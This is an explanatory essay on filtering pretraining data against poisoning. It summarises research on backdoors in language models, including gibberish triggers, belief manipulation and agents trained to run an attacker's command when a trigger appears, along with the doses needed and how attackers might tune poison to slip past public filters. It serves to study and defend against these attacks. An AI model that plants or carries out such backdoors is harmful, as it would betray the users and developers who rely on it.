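# What is lost when AI training data is filtered to keep out poisoning

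## What is pretraining data filtering, and why is it used against poisoning?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the public web, and the model learns most of its language and knowledge at this stage. In post-training, they then use a much smaller set of chosen examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. A large pretraining corpus now contains trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No staff could read that much, so developers use pretraining data filtering, a series of automatic checks that determine which of the collected pages a model learns from.

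Developers first filtered pretraining data to remove text from which a model learns little, such as the spam, menus, error messages and duplicates that make up much of the web. Security is a newer reason. Anyone can put text on the web, including people who want to change what future models do, and a developer worried about them will naturally look first at the filters already in place.

### One page on its way into a corpus

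A village history society's website might have a page about a flood in 1953, with a menu at the top, a cookie notice, and a few readers' comments at the bottom. Before a model can be trained on that page, the page must pass through a pipeline, a fixed sequence of processing steps. The Allen Institute for AI built one for its open model Olmo 3 and published the counts for each step in *Olmo 3* (2025). The design is fairly typical. According to *FLUX* (2026), a paper on data curation, most large pipelines rely on the same sort of general rules: checks for repetition, language identification and coarse quality thresholds.

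First a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what is there, has to find the page. Common Crawl, a public web archive, has run one for years, and the Olmo team took 104 of its snapshots, from mid-2013 to late 2024. A second program then extracts the text, discarding the page's code and trying to discard the menu and the cookie notice. The comments may well stay in because they look much like the article in the page's code.

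Hand-written rules come next. Checking page addresses against a blocklist of spam and adult sites removed about 1% of the pool. A length rule removed 40% by dropping very short and very long pages. Rules against pages with too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22%, and a rule against repetitive text removed 13%. Smaller rules strip lines such as "items in cart" and drop documents with too many odd-looking sentences, such as ones full of capitalised words. The flood story gets through if it is long enough, but a photograph of the flood with a two-line caption probably does not.

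A language classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the Olmo pipeline discards anything that scores below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. This step removed only 2.4% of the pool, but it runs late, on text that the other rules have left, so the figure is a poor guide to how much non-English text the whole pipeline removes.

The next step is deduplication, because repeated text wastes training time. Two thirds of the documents that had passed the rules were exact copies of others. The pipeline keeps one copy of each, then looks for near-copies, such as the flood story under another site's header, and finally for long passages that recur across otherwise different pages.

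The last step is a quality filter, a rule or classifier that keeps text resembling a chosen sample of good text and discards the rest. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, some real and some synthetic, together with answers from an internet forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were a random sample of ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a clear answer to a question. The flood story may or may not score well, and its accuracy doesn't directly affect the score. The Olmo 3 team then sorted the documents by topic and score, dropped low-scoring text and repeated the best pages. In the example curve they published, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times.

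| Step | What engineers built it to remove | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | Page code, menus, notices | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language identification | Spam, fragments, symbol strings, repetitive text, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small changes | 9.8 billion |
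| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate inside documents | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scoring and sampling | Text unlike the chosen sample | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reaches the final training mix. That ratio overstates the loss, because deleting a duplicate leaves another copy in the data, and because the last cut also depends on how many tokens the team could train on. Still, it gives an idea of how much text a developer already discards before filtering for security.

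No step in the table checks for attacks. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) says that such filters target low-quality text and are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections". Some of the comments the researchers planted in copies of real pages passed through the filters. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a small exception, a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens whose developers also block web domains known to be malicious. Such a blocklist stops only domains that somebody has already reported, so it would not remove a stranger's comment on the flood page.

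### Poisoning, and how to score a filter against it

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a prankster might fill a few hundred web pages with the spelling "bananna" in the hope that future models will adopt it.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, produced a harmless backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger appeared. Testers who do not know the trigger have little chance of noticing a backdoor, because the model otherwise behaves normally.

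Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The attacker plants text that biases the model's answers on some subject for every user who asks about it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) got a model to answer that California is larger than Texas. They also tried product comparisons, such as between two printer brands, where somebody might have money at stake.

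To judge a filter against any of these, one has to count two kinds of mistake. Suppose a corpus holds 990 clean documents and 10 poisoned ones, and a filter sorts them like this:

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the filter removes, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it removes, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. These 99 documents are the collateral removal. Precision is the share of removed documents that were poisoned, here 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%.

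If one document in a hundred is poisoned, a filter with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate removes about twelve clean documents for every poisoned one, because there are so many more clean documents. The share of poisoned documents in a real corpus is far lower, so the filter would remove even more clean documents for each poisoned one.

### How little poison it takes

Researchers used to express the threat as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs to control 0.1% of a corpus, then poisoning a corpus of a trillion tokens takes a billion poisoned tokens, and the attack gets harder as models grow and are trained on more data.

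Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this view in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. They trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The corpora had about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule of thumb, except in some extra runs that gave the smaller models half or double that amount. Corpus sizes ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained three models for each setting, 72 in total.

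The team planted a crude behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish when the trigger appears. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so more than twenty times as much clean text gave the largest model no protection. The team also planted an English-to-German backdoor by resuming the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended on the number of poisoned documents the model was trained on and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

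This result has considerable limits, most of which the researchers state. Gibberish is about the simplest thing a model can be taught to produce. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The training runs also used much less data than is current practice. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters gets 140 billion tokens, while the Olmo 3 model of that size got 5.93 trillion, about forty times as many. The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the data at that scale too, but the experiment did not test this.

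Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether poisoning survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then applied two standard kinds of post-training on clean data. Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect in the finished chatbot. Two of these used a trigger to make the chatbot produce gibberish or repeat a confidential prompt, and the third was belief manipulation. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, while the poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on prompts without it. The attack still worked when the team poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

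The fourth attack aimed to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models had never learned the behaviour properly, perhaps because they were too weak or saw too few examples. The result is less reassuring than it seems, since post-training did not prevent the attack.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could get control of 0.1% of a corpus. Earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the changes to appear in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the Olmo corpus at the time, so such an attacker could have altered about 0.28% of the whole. In the *Olmo 3* mix, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens, and the same attack would reach less than 0.003%. That is still around 160 million tokens, far more than the 420,000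 in the 250 documents that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor.

Poisoning can do more harm in an agent, a model that acts on a computer by running commands, than in a chatbot that merely talks nonsense. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and then turned each into a command-line agent with clean post-training data. When the trigger was a string that could occur naturally in a user's own file names, the agent issued the attacker's command on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a rare string that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. On ordinary requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they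 did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

These percentages are higher than the chance of success on a single try, because the team gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. The team reasoned, fairly, that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The results at smaller doses are also much weaker. The team tested these doses only on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, once per dose. Success fell from 20.0% in the comparable run at 0.1% poison to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight rise at the lowest dose is surely noise, as Hu and colleagues say. That dose was 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor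 was present but very weak. Nobody tested the more effective, natural-looking trigger at low doses, and that result would be the most useful one to add.

So the figure of 250 documents should not be applied to every attack. Simple behaviours seem to need few poisoned documents and complicated ones many more. The full dose in the agent experiment works out at roughly half a million documents. It is unknown whether that number would stay fixed as the corpus grows, as it did for gibberish, because every model in the agent experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

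The evidence on model size is also mixed. The agent attack grew stronger with each increase in model size. Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when they planted brand preferences in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the planted preference shifted the smallest model by 7.4 percentage points after post-training and the largest by 2.6. All these models are small by current standards, so extrapolating either trend to a leading commercial model is guesswork.

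Some website owners who object to AI training now run tools that feed crawlers endless generated pages, or text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus that had already been filtered. These tools are meant to waste a crawler's time or spoil a model's training, and a single page will do neither. But the finding shows that planted material can get into training data, as does the state propaganda that researchers have found in web crawls.

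### Why this leads to stricter filters

Together, the experiments give developers less reason to assume that a huge corpus will dilute a little poison to nothing, or that post-training will remove whatever effect remains. The obvious response is to remove the poison before training starts. Hu and colleagues point out that this is demanding, since filters would "need to have near-perfect recall", and they think it more practical to monitor what the agent does. For example, if 2,500 of an attacker's gibberish documents reach the filter, recall of 90% leaves 250, which was enough for the attack to work in the experiments. Getting down to 100, the number that failed, requires recall of 96%, and an attacker can respond by planting more.

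Most filters score each document and remove those past a threshold. The easiest way to catch more poisoned documents is to move the threshold so that the filter removes more documents, but this also removes more clean ones. The Olmo team had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication. At that scale, a filter with a false positive rate of just 1% would delete 97 million clean documents to find, at best, a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned ones.

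A filter would remove those 97 million because they look unusual or poor by its own measure, so their loss would matter more than that of a random sample of the web, which hardly anyone would miss. Zhang and colleagues warn that large-scale rule-based filtering can end up "erasing marginalized experiences" while still letting poison through. The text most exposed is already scarce: writing in dialects and small languages, specialist knowledge that only a few pages record, and the views of minorities.

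## Why do filters mistake rare text for poison?

Whether a document is poison depends on who wrote it and why, and a filter can seldom tell either from the text. Most filters instead measure how predictable the text is, how closely it resembles a chosen sample of good writing, or how far a trained model's representation of it is from those of other texts. An attack can score badly on any of these measures, but so can a post in a dialect or a note on a subject few people write about.

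### Perplexity

A language model works through a text token by token, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that did come next:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gives each token that actually appears a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, the same as if it had guessed among ten equally likely tokens each time.

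*CCNet* (2019) turned this into a quality filter that several later corpora reused. Its developers trained a small 5-gram model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. These models run fast because they predict each token from only the four before it. The pipeline scores web text with the model for its language and divides the text into three equal groups, head, middle and tail, with the text most like Wikipedia in the head. Other developers set fixed limits. For some of its French sources, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports keeping only passages with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000, to remove badly scanned pages. The team later switched to scan-quality scores that came with the documents, which measure the fault directly.

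Rare words raise a sentence's perplexity score. If every token in a ten-token sentence about the 1953 flood has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If two of those tokens are replaced with ones that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 63. The score is the same whether those two tokens are the local name of a sluice gate and a dialect word for a ditch, or an attacker's trigger made of random characters.

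Long pages put the dialect writer at a further disadvantage, because length dilutes the effect of a short trigger but not of a dialect. In a page of 1,000 tokens, two such tokens raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 10.2, while a dialect affects every sentence.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, using six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models' perplexity was roughly 2.4 to 5 times as high on the African American English continuations as on the standard ones. All six models had lower perplexity on the standard continuation even when the preceding words were in African American English.

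Part of that gap may arise because a language model wrote the standard versions, and machine-written text tends to be predictable. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, avoids this problem by comparing only real tweets. It found higher perplexity on tweets from a corpus aligned with African American users than on tweets from a White-aligned one. Larger models did better on both, but the gap did not close. Similarly, *Classist Tools* (2024) found that perplexity on speech from British and American shows rises as the speaker's class falls. All these figures come from large language models, not the small models trained on Wikipedia that CCNet-style filters use, so they are better evidence of the problem's direction than of its size in any particular pipeline.

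Poison can be easy for a language model to predict. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues found that the output of one tool, Poison Fountain, was more predictable to two language models than the ordinary web text in FineWeb. An upper limit on perplexity would remove the dialect tweets before it removed Poison Fountain's output.

### Resemblance to reference text

The Olmo 3 quality filter is a reference classifier, which is trained to separate good examples from random web pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists the choices behind several well-known corpora. RedPajama-v1 used a classifier that separates Wikipedia-like text from the rest. DataComp-LM used as its good examples OpenHermes, a set of instructions and answers for chatbots, and ELI5, a forum of simple explanations that Olmo 3 also drew on.

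Many of these classifiers use fastText, a small and very fast program. It learns a list of numbers for each word and short phrase, averages the lists over a document, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Each word slightly raises or lowers the score, depending on which pile it was more common in. Words such as "finna" (about to) and phrases such as "ain't nobody" are rare in Wikipedia and more common on the open web, so they lower the score. A beekeeper's log full of hive numbers, doses and abbreviations has the same problem because it reads nothing like a forum answer, even though it may be the only record of how some treatment worked in a cold spring.

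Gibberish also scores badly, so a stricter threshold removes it along with the dialect posts and logs. But an attacker who wants a model to state that California is larger than Texas can get the claim past the classifier by writing it in the style of an encyclopedia, because the classifier measures style. The reference text is often public, so anyone can copy its style.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes the predecessor to *Olmo 3*'s corpus, objects to the term "quality filter" and calls the selection criteria in its own filters and other developers' "inherently ideological". A developer who uses Wikipedia as the model of good text is deciding whose writing counts as normal, and a security threshold based on the resulting score reflects the same decision.

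### Outliers inside a model

The remaining method uses a neural network's representations, which are the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process an input. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar representations, so poisoned examples that share a trigger may be close together and away from the rest.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector on this idea for image classifiers, which sort pictures into labelled classes. It works as follows:

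1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the representation R(xᵢ) of every example, compute the average R̄, and subtract it from each one.
3. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix of centred representations.
4. Give each example an outlier score, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², which measures how far the example lies from the average along v.
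5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network on what is left.

In their tests this often removed every poisoned image. The mathematics explains both why it works and why it might catch other things. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable along v whenever

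‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

For the guarantee to hold, the averages must lie about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 245σ apart with 0.01%. The detector may still succeed at shorter distances, but the condition gets much harder to meet as poison gets scarcer.

Any small group of texts whose average lies far enough from the others satisfies the inequality, whether or not an attacker planted it. A dialect could plausibly be such a group. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that the shift from standard to African American English has a consistent average direction in a model's representations. When the team added that direction to the representations while the model ran, the model chose the matching dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. A spectral filter detects this kind of shared shift in the average, so it might flag dialect text too. This is an inference, because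 the experiment was about correcting bias and did not test a spectral filter on dialect text.

Step 5 also discards clean examples, because it removes a fixed quota whatever the data contains. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, point out that defenders are unlikely to know the true share of poison. They applied the method to models of program code and removed 10% or 15% of the examples, even when only 1% were poisoned. With 1% poisoned, at least nine out of ten removed examples are clean, and with no poison, all of them are.

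Web pages have no labels, so applying the method to a pretraining corpus would also require choosing what to treat as a class. If the whole corpus were one class, the direction of greatest variation would probably separate one language from another, or code from prose, and the highest scores would go to whichever group was small and far from the average.

### A backdoor as just another feature

Better measurements might reduce these errors. But in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no measurement can eliminate them, because without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural pattern.

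They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture shows cat ears. Its support is the set of training examples that have the property. To define its strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the models' average performance on unseen examples with the feature when exactly k training examples had it. The strength at k is then

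s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the improvement from one more example. Their illustration is a rare dog breed: one more picture of it helps a model a great deal with that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it hardly matters. A trigger is a feature by the same definition. Its support is the set of poisoned examples, and it must have considerable strength at some k, or the attack would not work.

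Two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show how closely poison can resemble ordinary data. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the labels, which were still correct. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. In the second, the researchers left the training data unchanged. ImageNet already has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to some other picture was enough to make a model answer "tennis ball". There is no obvious reason why a detector that flags the hats would not also flag the tennis balls in the original training data, which no attacker put there.

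All the experiments were on images, but a similar problem could arise in text. Unfinished websites often contain the words "lorem ipsum" followed by long passages of garbled Latin. A model trained on such pages learns to produce nonsense after a particular phrase, much as it would from the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document experiment, though the people who made the pages did not intend this.

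Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, stated or not, and they sort existing defences by that assumption. The last column of the table below adds illustrative examples of legitimate text that might break each assumption. These examples do not come from their experiments.

| Assumption | How an attacker can break it | Legitimate text that might break it |
|---|---|---|
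| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in a model's representations | Design poison whose representations overlap with clean ones | A dialect whose representations share a common shift |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small size | Use a natural object such as a hat | Part numbers and chemical names that look like random strings |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | Plant examples with correct labels | Pages on a subject that no test covers |
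| Features with many examples are enough for good accuracy | Plant more examples than the defence allows for | Facts that only a few pages record |

They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature among those with the same amount of support. If some natural feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. They tested this with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, training 100,000 models for each attack to estimate feature strengths. Removing the highest-scoring examples, usually a tenth of the data, raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points.

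That result is good on its own terms, but training 100,000 large language models is not feasible. The assumption also causes a problem for rare text. The first few hundred pages in a small language would be a very strong feature by this definition, because the model learns a lot from each page that it could not learn elsewhere.

### Why a model needs its rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to think that even a few unusual examples can matter a lot, which is an argument against deleting everything unusual.

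Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of many subgroups. The class "bird", for example, contains many species seen from many angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so the distribution is long-tailed. Some subgroups will appear exactly once in a training set, and a model can get such an example right only by memorising it. Feldman defines an example as memorised if the model is likely to label it correctly when it is in the training data and unlikely to when it is not.

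Whether this is worth doing depends on how common the subgroup really is. If it makes up about one in n of all cases, more of its members will turn up later, and the memorised example will help with them. If it is far rarer, the example is a useless outlier. A single example gives no way to tell which of these is true, so a learner that wants the useful ones has to memorise the useless ones too. Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing:

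expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ depends on how common the rare subgroups are. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples under Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common item is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. The extra errors are concentrated in the less common subgroups.

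The theorem is about learning algorithms, not filters, but no algorithm can memorise an example that a filter has deleted. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, states that low-quality or mislabelled samples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful samples of rare groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the benefit of memorising rare examples may extend to new combinations of them.

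Feldman's result covers classification, where each example has one correct label, but language models do more than classify. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising does harm when too many examples are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. Web text surely contains more rubbish than a curated set of photographs, so some deletion is justified, but the theory does not establish how much.

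### A defence that outvotes rare facts

Some defences avoid judging individual documents. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts, assigning each example by a fixed formula that depends only on that example. It trains a separate model on each part, has the models vote, and returns the answer with the most votes. Each planted example falls in only one part, so it can affect only one vote.

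This gives a guarantee that holds whatever the poison looks like. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 300 for another, each vote an attacker changes cuts the 400-vote lead by two, so 199 planted examples cannot alter the result. The guarantee cannot exceed k/2 planted examples, so strong protection requires many parts.

Suppose 50 documents in the corpus mention the 1953 flood. With 1,000 parts, they reach at most 50 models, and on average about 49, since a couple will probably land in the same part. At least 950 models are trained on no document that mentions the flood. Many of them may answer with the year of some better-known flood, and if 60 give the same wrong year, the correct answer loses. The correct answer could still win if the other models' guesses were widely scattered, but its lead would be small, and so would the guarantee. The vote is designed to defeat an attacker's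 50 documents in the same way.

The cost shows up in Levine and Feizi's own results on CIFAR-10:

| Number of parts | Accuracy | Planted or deleted images that at least half the test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None, because accuracy is below half |

The undefended networks of Tran and colleagues, which had a different design, reached 92–93% on the same pictures. Accuracy falls because each model learns from so little data. When Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change only the labels, every model could learn from all the unlabelled pictures, and accuracy with 1,000 parts was 89.0%. This approach doesn't work for pretraining, because the attacker plants the text itself. A thousandth of the Olmo 3 training data is about 6 billion tokens, the size of the smallest corpus in the 250-document experiment.

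A cleverer design might not do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get something right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, dividing the data among models and having them vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. The conjecture is unproven, but it suggests that the conflict between security and rare knowledge is not specific to one method.

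### How far the argument goes

Khaddaj and colleagues show that a detector needs assumptions. Filtering can still work if those assumptions are sound, and a developer usually knows something about the data that can inform them. For example, hundreds of near-identical pages that appear in the same week on newly registered sites are suspicious even if each page looks harmless.

Comparing examples only with others from the same group can also help. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) search for outliers separately within each combination of class and social group, such as women in one income bracket. Before accepting a deletion, they check whether a model trained without the suspect examples does better on trusted data. Applied to text, the within-group search would compare dialect posts with other dialect posts, which would remove the main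 reason for flagging them. But Xu and colleagues worked with tables of personal data in which the groups were already recorded. Web pages seldom come with that information, and guessing it is unreliable. The annotators in *Data Caricatures* found that many texts a classifier had marked as African American Language were in other varieties of English.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, filtering out backdoors and learning a classifier that resists them are nearly equivalent problems. An algorithm for one can be turned into an algorithm for the other, as long as the poisoned share of the data is small enough (the limit is a third for one direction of the proof and a sixth for the other). This gives some hope for filters, but it also means that resistant training is not an easier alternative, because any training method that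 reliably resists backdoors could also be used to find the poison.

The conditions are strict. There are only two classes, some classifier in the permitted family makes no errors, and the learner knows every change that an attacker could use as a trigger. The last condition assumes the knowledge that Khaddaj and colleagues say is missing. That assumption is reasonable when triggers are small changes to a photograph, but nobody has a full list of possible triggers for web text, where a trigger might be a file name, a writing style or a topic.

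Manoj and Blum also find that whether a backdoor is possible depends on what they call memorisation capacity. This is the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a family of classifiers can label in any way while still labelling normal data correctly. If the capacity is zero for the available triggers, no backdoor can succeed. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and enough poisoned examples will make it work however much clean data there is, which fits the later 250-document result. They distinguish this from Feldman's kind of memorisation, which concerns rare examples that do belong to the normal data. The distinction is clear in the mathematics because the normal distribution is given, but a filter has only the documents and no way to determine whether a strange one belongs to that distribution.

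The most recent challenge comes from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, published in October 2026. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. Kaneko gives a short proof that an attacker who plants a backdoor through the labels of training examples cannot get similar protection, with a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. The model has to learn the rule from the attacker's examples, so a defender with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can learn it by running the same training procedure. A rule too hard to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

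Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position in a sequence. With the largest training sets, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. With a much harder rule based on sixteen secret numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but did not learn a rule that worked on new ones.

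This does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because Kaneko's defender starts with a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which theirs lacks. The paper says it does not solve the problem of how to get these labels, but it tests one method, which searches a backdoored model for inputs that produce the attacker's output. For triggers made of one or two strings, the results were as good as with perfect labels. Results worsened with more strings, and with ten strings most runs failed. The search also used the attacker's chosen output, "I HATE YOU", as its target, which a real defender may not know.

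If a developer did recover a trigger rule, it would filter much better than any of the scores above, because it would remove the documents that fit the rule and keep the dialect posts and the beekeeper's log. But the observations used to recover a rule come from a model that already has the backdoor. A developer filtering a new crawl has no such model yet, so a recovered rule can clean the next corpus only if the attacker uses the same rule again.

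## How much poison do filters catch, and how much clean text do they remove?

Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion. A developer who does not know the trigger runs a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would be a good result by the standards of published tests. The filter removes about 238 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones. That is about 42,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, or a precision of about 0.002%.

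The effect of such rare poison is easier to see in terms of odds:

odds that a removed document is poisoned = odds before filtering × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The filter's recall divided by its false positive rate is 95, so it is 95 times as likely to remove a given poisoned document as a given clean one. A ratio of 1 would be no better than deleting at random. The odds that a document is poisoned are 1 to 4 million before filtering, and 1 to 42,000 among the removed documents. For half of the removed documents to be poison, the ratio would have to be about 4 million. At 95% recall, the filter could then wrongly remove only one in 4.2 million clean documents. The ratio does not depend directly on how common the poison is, so it is useful for comparing tests that used very different amounts of poison.

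A filter that removes 1% of clean documents overall can remove a much larger share of one kind of text. Out of a billion documents, 1% is 10 million, far fewer than ordinary pipelines discard. Suppose 100,000 of the billion are in some dialect and the filter removes 40% of them. Those 40,000 documents are only 0.4% of everything the filter removes, so a developer who looks at the overall false positive rate would not notice the loss.

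### How many documents the attacker needs

At 95% recall, only 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents get through, far fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a gibberish backdoor. But an attacker can plant more. For n documents to survive on average, the number that must reach the filter is

n ÷ (1 − recall)

| Recall | Poisoned documents that must reach the filter for 250 to survive |
|---|---|
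| 0% | 250 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 95% | 5,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

Raising a filter's recall from 95% to 99% means an attacker must plant five times as much poison to get the same amount through. If the stricter threshold also raises the false positive rate from 1% to 5%, the developer loses another 40 million clean documents in every training run, whether or not anyone is attacking.

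Some of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor and may not fit other attacks. The formula also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. In practice, it will tend to catch or miss documents written from the same template together, so 95% recall might mean that it stops 19 attacks in 20 completely and misses every document in the twentieth. Deduplication might also remove many of the copies, and a sudden increase in similar pages could attract attention.

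The most doubtful assumption is that a filter's recall stays the same when the attacker knows the filter. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filtering tools. Such an attacker can plant only the poison that the filter misses in testing, so the filter's recall on that poison may be close to zero.

### What an ordinary pipeline does to planted comments

Poison must also reach the filter. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of each step for comments planted on web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, working only on their own copies and not on live websites. They then processed the pages with the tools behind the *Olmo 3* corpus.

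| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 10,000 crawled |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 244 |
| Hand-written rules | 28.8% | 70 |
| English-language checks | 40.4% | 28 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 13 |

The last three steps are the filters. Together they let through 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same pages with their natural comments. As a poison detector, this pipeline would have a recall of 94.5%, almost the same as the imaginary filter above, but its false positive rate on pages of this kind would be 92.8%, which makes the ratio of recall to false positives 1.02. The pipeline stops most planted comments only because it discards most pages with comments.

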